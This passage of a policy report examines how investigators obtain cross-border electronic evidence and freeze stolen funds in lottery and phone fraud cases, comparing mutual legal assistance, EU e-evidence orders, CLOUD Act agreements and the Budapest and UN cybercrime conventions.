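### How long replies take

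Replies to requests for evidence normally take six to 24 months, according to the best-known estimate. It comes from the *T-CY assessment report* (2014) by the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which represents the members of the Budapest Convention. The committee also found that states abandoned many requests and the investigations that depended on them.

The committee sent its members and observers a questionnaire in February 2013 and collected answers and comments from 42 states until November 2014. Most of the states could not count their requests for stored data. Turkey reported sending 364 in 2012 and receiving 11, while the United States reported only "hundreds" in each direction. The range of six to 24 months therefore reflects officials' experience rather than an average of timed requests. The 42 states did not include Jamaica, and the only Caribbean island state among them was the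 Dominican Republic.

The newest survey evidence is in Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), which covers 2024. The two EU agencies, one for police cooperation and one for prosecutors, surveyed 197 police officers and 63 judicial authorities in the EU. When asked for their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU, 73 per cent of the judicial respondents named the length of the procedure, 38 per cent named late replies in urgent cases, and 37 per cent named incomplete replies.

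The survey had no question about how many months a reply took, so its results cannot show whether the procedure has become faster since 2014. One police officer wrote that the procedure was "generally too slow" and would have been useless in the case at hand.

### How long the records last

A slow reply can come too late, because companies delete records. In the same survey, 41 per cent of the EU's judicial respondents had found that data was already gone when they asked for it. That figure understates the problem, because it is a share of all respondents, including the 43 per cent who had made no such requests in 2024. Of those who had made requests, about 72 per cent (26 of 36) had lost data this way at least once.

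The question was about data that no longer existed when the authority submitted its request, so processing requests faster would not have saved it. The investigators would have had to ask sooner or get someone to preserve the data while they prepared the paperwork.

| Procedure or record | Time |
|---|---|
| EU production order in an emergency | 8 hours |
| Ordinary EU production order | 10 days |
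| EU preservation order | 60 days, plus 30 if extended |
| US preservation request | 90 days, plus 90 if renewed |
| Billing records of long-distance calls that US telephone companies must keep | 18 months |
| Reply to a request for mutual legal assistance (2013–14 estimate) | 6 to 24 months |

American law does not generally require internet companies to keep connection logs for the police. The EU has had no common retention rule since its highest court struck down the Data Retention Directive in 2014. Companies may therefore delete a log of who used an internet address at a given time long before they delete a billing record.

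Delays in a typical fraud case make this worse. A victim may pay for a year before telling anyone, and the police may need another six months to link the complaint with others. By then, an American company may lawfully have deleted even the billing record of the first call. Dwayne Anderson was indicted 65 months after his last offence, so investigators must either have obtained any such records well before the grand jury met or have done without them.

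### Faster routes

Investigators have several ways to get around the formal procedure, but the two most powerful are closed to Caribbean states.

| Route | What it provides | Who can use it | Caribbean states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal police contact | Leads, public records, voluntary statements | Any police force | Yes |
| Preservation request | A saved copy, which the company holds until a formal order arrives | Foreign police, usually with help from American police | Yes |
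| Voluntary disclosure | Account details and logs | Any force the company accepts | Yes, at the company's discretion |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Messages and other records, directly from US companies | Britain and Australia | None |
| EU production order | Messages and other records from companies operating in the EU | Judicial authorities in every EU state except Denmark | None |

#### Informal police contact

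States that answered the Cybercrime Convention Committee used contact between police forces 10 to 50 times as often as mutual legal assistance. According to Jamaica's guidelines, its police could identify witnesses and property owners for a foreign force, or look up a company in the public register, without a formal request. They could not get a search warrant or court order that way. In most countries, information from such contacts cannot serve as evidence at trial.

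A joint investigation avoids some of this. If Jamaican detectives open their own case, they can get a Jamaican warrant, seize a phone and tell their American partners what they found, and the formal request for the evidence can follow. Jamaica made possessing identity information an offence in 2013, which makes such a case easier to open.

#### Preservation and voluntary disclosure

A preservation request keeps records from being deleted but does not give investigators access to them. Jamaican police can ask an American agency to send one, and some countries can also use the round-the-clock contacts set up under the Budapest Convention. American law provides for 180 days of preservation, including the renewal, which is only about as long as the fastest normal reply took in the 2014 assessment.

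Voluntary disclosure has become the main route for European police. In 2024, EU authorities sent 303,289 requests to eight companies, about 3.5 times as many as in 2018, and 76 per cent succeeded, according to Europol and Eurojust. Success rates varied widely between companies, with Google at 83 per cent and Reddit at 10 per cent. Companies refuse requests that go to the wrong legal entity, give no valid legal basis, lack a unique account identifier or ask for everything the company has.

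American law lets companies give account details to foreign police without a court order, so a Jamaican detective can request them this way too. But among the judicial authorities surveyed outside the EU, the most common difficulty was finding out how and where to send a request, which 62 per cent named. Only 22 responses came from outside the EU, and none came from a Caribbean island.

Records obtained this way may also be harder to use in court. Canadian respondents said their main complication was the sworn statement that the records are authentic. The treaty between the United States and Jamaica solves that problem with its certificate, but a company that gives records to a foreign police force voluntarily has no duty to sign one.

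#### CLOUD Act agreements

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets the American government make agreements that allow another country's authorities to send orders for data directly to American companies. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. To qualify, a country must satisfy the US Attorney General that its law protects privacy and civil liberties. Its orders must concern serious crime and may not target Americans or anyone in the United States.

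According to a Justice Department report to Congress in late 2024, British authorities sent about 20,000 orders to American companies in the first two years, most of them to intercept live communications. American authorities sent 63 orders to British companies in the same period.

An agreement with Jamaica would help Jamaican prosecutors try a lottery scammer locally. They could get the scammer's messages from an American service without waiting for the Justice Department, although they would still need mutual legal assistance to get the account records of a money mule in Miami. The agreement would help the Florida agent less, because American companies already have to obey American warrants for data they store abroad, and the telephone company in Kingston would be outside US jurisdiction unless it also did business in the United States.

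#### The EU's new orders

The EU's rules on electronic evidence began to apply on 18 August 2026. A judicial authority in one member state can now order a company's establishment or legal representative in another member state to hand over or preserve data (CADE, *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*). Companies have ten days to produce data, or eight hours in an emergency (McCann FitzGerald, *E-Evidence Regulation*). An American company that serves European customers must have a representative in the EU who can receive these orders.

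No Caribbean state can issue one. Prosecutors in Guadeloupe and Martinique can, because these islands are part of France and EU law applies there.

Many governments were not ready. ComplexDiscovery reported that the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states in March, and that by late July only 11 had adopted implementing laws. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) described significant gaps in the Netherlands and elsewhere. Even so, authorities had begun sending orders by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026).

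It is too early to know whether companies meet the deadlines. At a meeting on 26 and 27 November, cybercrime prosecutors were still discussing how to adapt (Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence*). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, expects hundreds of thousands of orders a year.

That volume could hurt countries outside the system. In the SIRIUS survey, a Danish officer feared that companies would stop prioritizing voluntary requests, on which Denmark relies heavily. The same could happen to Jamaica, because a company that has ten days to answer a binding order from Germany has good reason to put off a voluntary request from Kingston.

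Caribbean states have a treaty to help one another with evidence in serious cases, and Saint Lucia has written it into law (Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia, *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2021)*). The treaty may help if the caller is in Jamaica and the bank account is in Saint Lucia, but it does not bind American companies.

### Records held by AI companies

A fraudster who uses a commercial chatbot leaves behind an account, payment details, IP addresses and perhaps the prompts. Dated prompts can help prove intent and connect a draft with the message a victim received an hour later.

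Few police officers depend on such records yet. In the Europol and Eurojust survey, EU police respondents could choose up to five online services that mattered most to their investigations. Only 8 per cent, or about 16 officers, included AI platforms, while 65 per cent chose social media. The share choosing AI platforms was zero a year earlier.

In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Agents investigating a child-abuse website asked OpenAI who had entered prompts that a suspect had described to an undercover officer. The agents identified the suspect by other means.

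Fraud investigators could try something similar, since victims often keep the messages they receive. If a model wrote them, its provider might be able to find the account that generated the same text. This works only if the provider still has the chat and the fraudster did not rewrite or translate the text elsewhere. Searching every customer's chats for one sentence would also intrude on many innocent people, so judges may well refuse to allow it unless the police can narrow the search.

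If the provider is American, a Jamaican prosecutor who wants the prompts will probably have to go through both countries' central authorities. It is also unclear whether the EU's new orders apply to every chatbot. The rules cover services that let users communicate with one another and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves conversations arguably belongs in the second group, but its provider could claim that storage is incidental.

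If the fraudster runs a downloaded model at home, there is no provider to ask for records. Any chat history is on the fraudster's own computer, so the police must identify the suspect before they can find it. Jamaican magistrates can issue a search warrant at another country's request, but the application must name the person or premises to search. If the model runs on rented computers, the hosting company should at least have billing details.

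Investigators who cannot get a fraudster's AI prompts can still seek other evidence. The fraudster needs a telephone or messaging account to reach victims and a way to collect their money, and those services keep records whether or not AI wrote the script. Prosecutors convicted Sanjay Williams and Lavrick Willocks without using AI prompts as evidence.

AI also weakens some of the remaining evidence. A telephone company's certificate proves that a call took place on a certain account, but a recording of the call is weaker proof of who spoke if the caller could have used a cloned voice.

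### AI tools for investigators

Police already use AI to sort through evidence. One officer in the SIRIUS survey called image classification essential and advised running it only offline or on internal networks to keep sensitive data from leaking. Others expected AI to help them process large datasets and communicate with foreign colleagues. The survey recorded these opinions but did not measure how much time AI saved or how many mistakes it made.

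Sky News reported in 2024 that Avon and Somerset Police in Britain had tested a tool called Söze, which went through the evidence in 27 complex cases in about 30 hours. The police estimated that people would have needed up to 81 years, or three years per case. Nobody would have read all of the evidence, so the estimate overstates the labour the tool saved. The tool's speed also does not show how much important evidence it found or missed.

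How much AI helps depends on what is causing the delay. Machine translation can help an investigator read Chinese messages from a scam centre, but it doesn't speed up a request between the United States and Jamaica, which both work in English. A drafting tool could help more there by flagging a missing account identifier or an incomplete statement of the offence, since these omissions lead to refusals and delays. AI could also help group complaints that use the same script, although fraudsters can now easily use a model to reword the script for every victim.

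Faster drafting can even make the wait longer. Suppose a central authority receives 100 requests a year and can process all of them. If better software lets foreign investigators send 150, the backlog grows by 50 a year. After two years it reaches 100, and a new request waits a year before anyone starts on it. To keep up, the requested state would need to check requests faster and provide more court time, since a judge still has to make the order.

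### Objections to giving police direct access

Critics object that direct access removes a check. Under mutual legal assistance, officials in the company's own country examine the request and can refuse it. The EU's new rules let a prosecutor demand a subscriber's details from a company in another state without anyone there reviewing the demand first, as ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out* points out.

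Lighter checks seem acceptable when police want only a name and address. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that police can match an IP address to a subscriber's identity without prior court review if they use it only for identification and cannot draw precise conclusions about the person's private life. The new EU rules are stricter for more revealing data. A judge or court must approve an order for messages, and if the suspect lives outside the state issuing the order, that state must normally notify the authorities in the company's country, who can object.

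In another 2024 ruling, the court allowed access to revealing traffic and location data only for serious offences, and only if a court or independent body could refuse the request. A single $35 delivery fraud might not count as serious, but police may need the data to link it to hundreds of others.

Direct access also leaves companies to decide whether a request is genuine. Several companies told Europol and Eurojust that verifying police officers' identities was a problem. Criminals have used hacked police email accounts to send companies false emergency requests for customer data. The EU addresses this with a shared computer system through which authorities send their orders. A small country outside that system has to rely on companies recognising its officers, and companies have reason to be cautious about requests from officers they don't recognise.

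Defence lawyers also object on grounds of fairness at trial. When a Jamaican court takes evidence for an American case, the treaty allows the defendant or a lawyer to question the witness. There is no such hearing when a company uploads a file to a police portal. This is a small loss for routine account records, since the defence can still challenge the records at trial.

The older procedure is also unfair to defendants in some respects. The treaty exists solely for law enforcement and gives private persons no right to obtain evidence. A defendant who claims that someone else used his account may need the company's login records as much as the prosecutor does, but he has to persuade the authorities to request them.

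## What the Budapest and United Nations cybercrime conventions add

The mutual assistance treaty between the United States and Jamaica covers only requests between those two countries. A government that wanted the same arrangement with every country that might hold evidence would have to negotiate dozens of treaties. One small, poor country gave this as a reason for joining the Budapest Convention, according to the Council of Europe's *The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2020). Joining immediately obliged dozens of states to help it.

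The UN Cybercrime Convention could extend such duties to China, India and Russia, which have stayed outside the Budapest Convention, but it has not yet taken effect. The United States and Jamaica, the two countries in the lottery-scam cases, seem to have no cybercrime treaty in common, and they still rely on their bilateral treaties. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention but has not signed the UN one, while Jamaica has signed the UN convention but does not appear to have joined the Budapest one.

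### Whether a lottery scam fits the fraud offence

Both conventions oblige member states to create certain criminal offences, including one for fraud. Article 8 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) applies to anyone who dishonestly causes another person to lose property by entering, altering or deleting computer data, or by interfering with a computer system. The fraudster typically manipulates a machine, as in a Romanian case from 2016 in which a group tampered with more than 20 cash machines in under 90 minutes and withdrew €800,000. Police caught one man with €17,000, and a court sentenced him to four years for computer fraud and taking part in an organised crime group.

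In a lottery scam, the telephone and the bank's computers work as they should, and the victim sends money because she believes a lie. A prosecutor could argue that the scammer caused the loss by inputting data, such as a false caller ID or a typed message. The argument is strained, because the victim would have lost the same money if the scammer had told her the lie in person.

The UN convention fits a lottery scam much better than the Budapest convention does. Article 13, as given in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), repeats the two Budapest methods and adds "deception as to factual circumstances" through an information and communications technology system. The deception must lead the victim to do something she would not otherwise have done, and the offender must intend a dishonest gain. A caller who invents a prize to collect a fee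 meets every part of this definition, whether a person or a language model composed the lie, provided the user intended the fraud.

A telephone counts as such a system if it is part of a group of connected devices and at least one of them runs a program that gathers, stores and processes electronic data. A smartphone easily meets this test, and so does an internet telephone line like Damion Barrett's. An old landline handset does not meet it on its own, but the network behind it almost certainly does. The letters in Jenel Rowe's case came by post, so Article 13 would apply only if the senders also deceived people by telephone or online.

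The fraud offences in both conventions require an actual loss, but most people a fraudster contacts never pay. The Budapest Convention requires member states to punish attempted computer fraud unless they opt out, while the UN convention lets each state choose whether to punish attempts. Neither treaty requires states to punish possession of a list of names, which Jamaica made an offence in its 2013 Act.

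### The two treaties compared

| Subject | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud offence | Manipulating data or systems (Art. 8) | The same, plus deception through a system (Art. 13) |
| Jurisdiction | Territory; a state's own nationals unless it opts out (Art. 22) | Territory; nationality of offender or victim if a state chooses (Art. 22) |
| Extradition | The treaty's own offences, if both countries' maximum sentence is at least one year (Art. 24) | The treaty's own offences, if they are crimes in both countries (Art. 37) |
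| Preservation of data | At least 60 days (Art. 29) | At least 60 days (Art. 42) |
| Contact point open day and night | Yes (Art. 35) | Yes (Art. 41) |
| Electronic evidence a state must share | For any crime (Arts. 23 and 25) | For the treaty's own offences and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years (Art. 35) |

#### Evidence

The Budapest Convention helps with lottery scams mainly through its rules on evidence. Eurojust's *Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2024) explains that members must help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime, even a murder committed without a computer. The scam's poor fit with Article 8 therefore hardly matters to an investigator who wants a caller's records.

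The UN convention requires countries to share evidence only for the offences it defines and for serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Jamaica's 2013 Act allows up to 20 years for lottery scams, so they qualify on this ground too. The threshold doesn't depend on the amount stolen, so a fraud that takes a single $35 delivery fee can count as a serious crime.

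Negotiators thought it important to distinguish the offences the UN convention establishes from those it only covers, according to an explanatory note from UNODC, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. For example, if a scam were conducted entirely by post, the convention could help police get electronic evidence, such as online bank records, but its extradition article would not apply.

Countries that already have a mutual assistance treaty with each other keep using its procedure unless they agree to switch. If the United States and Jamaica both joined the UN convention, their 1989 treaty would still govern most of the paperwork, but they would gain the convention's contact points and its rules on preserving data.

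Those preservation rules would help when a formal reply takes longer than the 180 days that data can be preserved under American law. Under both conventions, a state that receives a formal request must keep the data until it decides on the request. The requesting state does not normally have to show dual criminality to get data preserved, so police can secure a chat history before lawyers have compared the two countries' fraud laws.

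The contact points can give technical advice, arrange the preservation of data and help locate suspects. Under the UN convention, they can also provide data in an emergency, which the treaty defines as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. That definition might cover a trafficked worker held in a scam centre, but it does not cover a pensioner about to send her savings abroad.

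The Budapest Convention, unlike the UN convention, lets police open data stored in another member state if a person with authority over it voluntarily consents. Hungarian police used this power when a murder suspect logged into his account with an American company for them. If Jamaica were a member, detectives in Montego Bay could read the messages in an arrested scammer's American email account with his consent, without sending a request to Washington. Most scammers would refuse, but one who hoped for a lighter sentence might agree.

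Both conventions also require states to let their authorities order subscriber details from companies that offer services in their territory. According to Eurojust, some Budapest members think such an order can reach a company with no office in that territory, but a company with no staff or property in Jamaica could still ignore a Jamaican order. The provision also may not cover AI companies, because the treaties define a service provider mainly as a business that lets users communicate. That uncertainty matters less for ordinary requests, because the company's home state can order any person or firm on its territory to produce stored data.

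#### Jurisdiction and extradition

Both conventions require a state to claim jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, but neither defines where a fraud takes place when the caller and the victim are in different countries. States investigating the same conduct must consult one another where appropriate, but no article gives any of them priority.

Article 37 of the UN convention adds the convention's offences, including fraud by deception, to every existing extradition treaty between its members. The convention can also serve as the extradition treaty between two countries that have none. Azerbaijan has agreed to use it this way, and Vietnam will do so with any state that does the same.

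Under the United Nations convention, a state that refuses to extradite a suspect only because he is its citizen must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the other state asks. China and Brazil, whose laws forbid such extraditions, have signed the convention. The Budapest Convention has similar rules, but they apply only to the offences it defines, so they may not help with a telephone scam.

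Neither convention would do much to speed up a contested extradition. Under the UN convention, states are to "endeavour to expedite extradition procedures", subject to their own law, and that law and existing treaties set the grounds for refusal. A suspect in Jamaica would still have the same hearing and appeals.

### The Second Additional Protocol

According to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, members of the Budapest Convention negotiated a faster way to get evidence because the data they need may be in several countries or an unknown one. The agreement opened for signature in May 2022.

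Under the protocol, investigators can order a company in another member state to disclose subscriber details. If the company refuses or does not answer within 30 days, they can send the order to that state's government. The government must make reasonable efforts to deliver it to the company within 45 days, and the company then has 20 days to hand over subscriber details or 45 days for traffic data. This route should produce a name about two months after the government receives the order, compared with six months or more for a typical formal request. Investigators still need mutual legal assistance to obtain messages, except in an emergency, and a state can opt out of direct orders to its companies.

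In an emergency, one country's contact point can ask another's to obtain stored data from a company without a formal request. An emergency again means a danger to life or safety, so the procedure would rarely help stop a payment. The protocol also lets states set up joint investigation teams, whose members can agree in advance how to gather and share evidence. Such a team would suit a scheme with callers in one country and money mules in another.

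The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and after four years it had four. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, according to eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Hungary followed in February 2026 (Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX* (2026)), and Costa Rica ratified it that spring (CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*).

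Norway became the 51st state to sign the Second Additional Protocol in July 2025, according to CADE's *Norway signs Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), and Bosnia and Herzegovina signed that November. But only four states had ratified it. The United States, which signed in 2022, was not one of them, and its absence matters most because American companies hold so much of the data.

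### Who has joined

Papua New Guinea became the 82nd member of the Budapest Convention in May 2026. Two other states had signed without ratifying, and 13 more had been invited to join, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

The UN convention has more signatures than the Budapest convention but almost no members. The United Nations counts 71 states and the European Union as having signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, though some news reports said 72 states. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

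The United Nations convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th state ratifies it. Qatar ratified it in February 2026 and Azerbaijan and Vietnam followed in April, but no other state did so in the next seven and a half months. A ratification by the European Union would not count towards the 40.

Jamaica, Cuba and the Dominican Republic were the three independent Caribbean island states that signed in Hanoi. None of them had ratified by May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. They cannot have ratified since, because the three ratifications Propp counts are the same three the database lists. The database shows no other Caribbean island state signing by 29 September. It lists 95 signatories at that date, including the European Union, so at least one more has signed since.

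The Dominican Republic is also a member of the Budapest Convention and signed its Second Additional Protocol in January 2023. Jamaica could not join that protocol without first joining the main convention. Jamaica signed the UN convention in Hanoi, which shows that it intends to join, but the signature does not oblige it to answer any requests.

The list of signatories matters for scam-centre cases as well as lottery scams. Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and the Philippines have signed, but Myanmar, which also has scam centres, had not by the end of September. If an operator in Jamaica uses an American model to deceive a Canadian and collects the money in Panama, the case involves three countries that have signed and one, the United States, that has not, and the prompts are held there.

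*From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) considers the United States' absence from the United Nations convention a serious weakness, because most of the data that foreign governments want is in the United States. It quotes an organisation that fights transnational crime, which predicted that without American participation "the treaty's operational value will be close to zero". That prediction is too pessimistic for some frauds. If a scam centre in Cambodia targets Thais through a local telephone company and local banks, the police may not need any American records.

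### What membership has changed in practice

The only evidence of how these conventions work in practice concerns the Budapest Convention, and most of it comes from the Council of Europe, which runs that convention. The Council based its 2020 review mainly on what member states told it. It called the review a snapshot, not a detailed evaluation, and warned that the statistics were incomplete and probably understated use of the treaty.

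The Budapest Convention's clearest effect is on legislation. By February 2020, 153 UN member states had used it as a guideline or source when reforming their laws, more than twice the number that had joined. About 106 states had adopted offences broadly matching the convention's, but only 82 had most of its specific investigative powers, which let a state preserve and produce data when another country asks.

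The Council of Europe credits much of this progress to the convention and its training programmes. Some states would surely have passed cybercrime laws anyway, and a country can copy the convention's text without joining. The Dominican Republic's cybercrime law took effect in April 2007, nearly six years before the country joined.

Cooperation is harder to measure. Georgia has few assistance treaties with countries outside Europe, so it has relied on the convention. Georgia took part in an operation against a network that used malicious software to steal an estimated $100 million from more than 41,000 victims. Its prosecutors depended heavily on foreign evidence, and the network's leader received seven years in prison. The case shows that the convention can support a large prosecution, but Georgia chose it as an example of success, and nobody has compared it with similar cases that failed.

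France reported sending 50 requests for electronic data under the convention in 2019 and handling 20 from abroad. These numbers are small for a country of its size, but they leave out requests that France made under other treaties.

The most relevant figures come from Costa Rica, which recorded 6,342 cyber fraud cases from 2014 to 2019. Of these, 94 led to criminal prosecutions, or about 1.5 per cent. Costa Rica joined the convention in January 2018, so most of that period came before membership, and the review does not give separate figures for the later years. After joining, Costa Rica set up a specialist prosecution unit, and investigators broke up two fraud groups that had separate teams for deceiving victims, recruiting money mules and moving the proceeds. The new unit may explain this success better than the treaty does, although membership seems to have prompted the government to create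 the unit.

### The human rights dispute over the UN convention

Critics opposed a UN treaty before anyone had drafted it. Human Rights Watch (2021) warned that many of the states behind it "use cybercrime as a cover to crack down on rights". Russia, which had proposed the treaty, wanted it to include offences of extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

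Democratic governments kept those offences out. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) credits them for this but still calls the result "a deeply flawed treaty, in its drafting language and its substance". *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, goes further and accuses Russia and China of "exporting oppression around the world" and using the United Nations as legal cover.

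More than 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, including the United States, shared some of this concern during the negotiations. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that they warned governments could misuse the text for "acts of domestic and transnational repression".

The concern is mostly about the duty to share evidence of serious crimes, because the UN convention defines a serious crime by the length of its sentence, and each state sets its own sentences. If a government punishes insulting the president with five years in prison, the insult counts as a serious crime, and the government can ask another member for a critic's private messages.

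Defenders of the UN convention answer that a state can refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for political opinions. The convention also states that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that the Council of Europe's cybercrime division concluded that the convention is "a narrow criminal justice treaty" and "largely consistent with the Budapest Convention". They add that its safeguards go beyond those in earlier UN crime treaties.

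Other supporters stress the need to cooperate against crime. At the signing in Hanoi, the UN called the convention "a powerful, legally binding instrument", according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Agusman and Rosandry (2026) argue in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* for ratifying it "before borderless syndicates outrun the law". Việt Nam News reported that Vietnam's ambassador to the UN said he hoped swift ratification would help ensure "rights, interests and shared prosperity for all". Critics would point out that Vietnam has a history of censoring the internet.

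The Budapest Convention's text imposes a broader duty than the UN convention's, since Budapest members must share electronic evidence of any crime. But the two conventions differ more in their membership. Many Budapest members are democracies with independent courts, and their governments have been interpreting the treaty together for two decades. The UN convention permits a state to refuse a request on political grounds but does not require it to, so it should protect a government critic if the state receiving the request wants to protect him, but offers little protection if both governments want to punish him.

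The dispute continues over a possible protocol that would add more crimes to the UN convention. China's proposal would make it an offence to intentionally spread false information with AI. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), it would also allow advertising, technical support and payment companies to be held liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. That liability would reach businesses that fraudsters depend on. Russia has again proposed extremism offences, along with wider surveillance powers.

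The European Union, Norway, New Zealand and Britain have urged restraint. Britain wants states to show first that the UN convention is insufficient and that other international agreements leave a gap. A separate offence for fraud committed with AI would fail that test, because Article 13 already covers deception through a computer system, regardless of what software wrote the words.

UN members will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol. They could not adopt one soon, because the convention must first have at least 60 members. In January 2026, governments failed to agree on how far civil society groups may take part in meetings of member states, so it is unclear how closely outsiders will be able to monitor the treaty's use.

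### Deadlines, staff and penalties

Neither main convention sets a fixed deadline for answering a request. Under Article 40 of the UN convention, the requested state must act "as soon as possible" and take account of any deadline the requesting state suggests and justifies. It must also give reasons for a refusal and answer reasonable questions about progress. An investigator would find out sooner that a request had failed, but a central authority with a two-year backlog could still say it was acting as soon as possible.

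The UN convention requires each state to keep trained and equipped people at its contact point day and night. It does not provide those people, and the state receiving a request normally pays the ordinary costs of carrying it out. The convention only encourages richer members to contribute money and training.

A state that never replies faces little risk of punishment. Member states will review how the convention is working, but the process is meant to encourage cooperation, not punish, according to Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention*. A government could demand arbitration and, if the two sides could not organise it within six months, go to the International Court of Justice. Governments are unlikely to do that over a caller's phone records, and all three states that have ratified the convention have opted out of the procedure.

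Where the UN convention's own procedure applies, however, an overloaded state may refuse requests about matters "of a de minimis nature", meaning too small to justify the work. It may also refuse to help confiscate property of very low value. These rules would protect a small central authority from having to handle many requests about $35 frauds, but police in the victims' countries would then have to link hundreds of complaints to one offender before they could expect help.

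## Stopping the money and acting against the companies that fraudsters use

Getting a foreign caller's records can take a year, but the victim's money may leave the first account within minutes. Police and banks therefore try to freeze the money before anyone knows who the caller is. Governments can also act against the businesses that fraudsters rely on, such as banks and telephone companies, which are usually easier to find than the fraudsters.

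### The first hours after a payment

*Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) uses Lloyds Bank data on £7.2 million that left the accounts of known money mules during eight weeks of 2024. Nearly 28 per cent of the money these accounts received left within 15 minutes, and another 25 per cent left within the hour. Less than 15 per cent remained after 24 hours.

Suppose a man in Ohio sends $60,000 to a mule. At the rates in the Lloyds data, about $43,000 would remain in the mule's account after 15 minutes, $28,000 after an hour, and less than $9,000 after a day. A mule may well forward the whole sum at once, so these figures reflect the chance of finding the money more than the actual balance.

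If the man realises at noon that he has been cheated, he should call his bank, which can ask the receiving bank to return the transfer. He or the bank must also file a complaint with the police or the FBI's complaint centre. The complaint has to include the date, currency and amount of the transfer, the banks and their countries, and the names and numbers of both accounts, since a missing account number can cause hours of delay.

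The FBI's Recovery Asset Team then checks the complaint. If the receiving account is in the United States, the team asks the bank to freeze the money. If the account is abroad, the case also goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. FinCEN sends the details to its counterpart in the receiving country, but it cannot order a foreign bank to act. The counterpart can stop the payment only if its own country's law allows it.

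Success is most likely if the police hear about a transfer within 72 hours, according to FinCEN (2026). That seems long compared with the Lloyds data, but those data describe a domestic system of instant payments. International transfers can take longer to arrive, and a mule may need time to move a very large sum. Still, if a victim waits until the third day, the mule may already have moved the money.

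Established contacts with banks also help to stop stolen money. In August 2025 a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster who impersonated their lawyers. Their real lawyers repeatedly tried and failed to reach the receiving bank. The Recovery Asset Team then contacted the bank, which found the full amount still in the account and held it, according to the FBI.

A freeze can protect later victims too. In March 2025 the team had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from an elderly home buyer in Missouri. The account's owner was also a fraud victim and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the Oregon bank recalled it.

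### What the FBI froze in 2025

The FBI used this procedure, which it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, in 3,900 incidents in 2025, and banks froze 58 per cent of the money at stake. Subtracting the losses in the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* from the overall total gives the amount at stake abroad.

| Destination of the money | Incidents | Amount at stake | Frozen | Share frozen | Average per incident |
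|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% | $233,000 |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% | $1.0 million |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% | $298,000 |

The frozen share was nine percentage points lower when the money went abroad, a surprisingly small difference given the extra steps. But the FBI starts the procedure only when a case meets its criteria, so the 58 per cent success rate covers only those cases.

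Few frauds reach this stage. The 3,900 incidents equal 0.9 per cent of the 452,868 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud that year, and the frozen money equals 3.8 per cent of the $17.7 billion in reported losses. There was about one international incident for every 1,400 complaints.

Older people, the usual targets of lottery scams, benefit least. The FBI used the procedure in 642 incidents with victims aged 60 and over, and banks froze $32.9 million. That is about 0.4 per cent of the $7.7 billion this age group reported losing to all crimes, compared with 3.3 per cent for complainants of all ages.

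One reason is that the system developed around large transfers by businesses. In 2019 the FBI's international procedure accepted only wires of at least $50,000, according to *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), a notice from ALTA, the American land title industry group. A pensioner who sent $2,000 a month to Jamaica for two years would have lost $48,000 without making any payment that qualified. The FBI now encourages victims to file a complaint whatever the amount, but the average international incident still involves $1 million.

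Victims also do not get back all the money that is frozen. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 392 referrals involving $362.6 million. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million, and victims got back $95.5 million, or about 26 cents of each dollar reported. Some of the remaining frozen money may be returned later, but delay is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because victims have received only about 56 per cent of all the money frozen through the programme since 2015. Several victims may claim the same balance, or the account holder may contest the freeze in a foreign court.

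Business email compromise, in which someone impersonates a supplier or executive to redirect a company's payment, made up half of the money frozen that year, and phone scams made up about a tenth. A company often discovers the fraud when the real supplier asks for its money, whereas a lottery victim may believe in the prize for months.

### Payments that leave little to freeze

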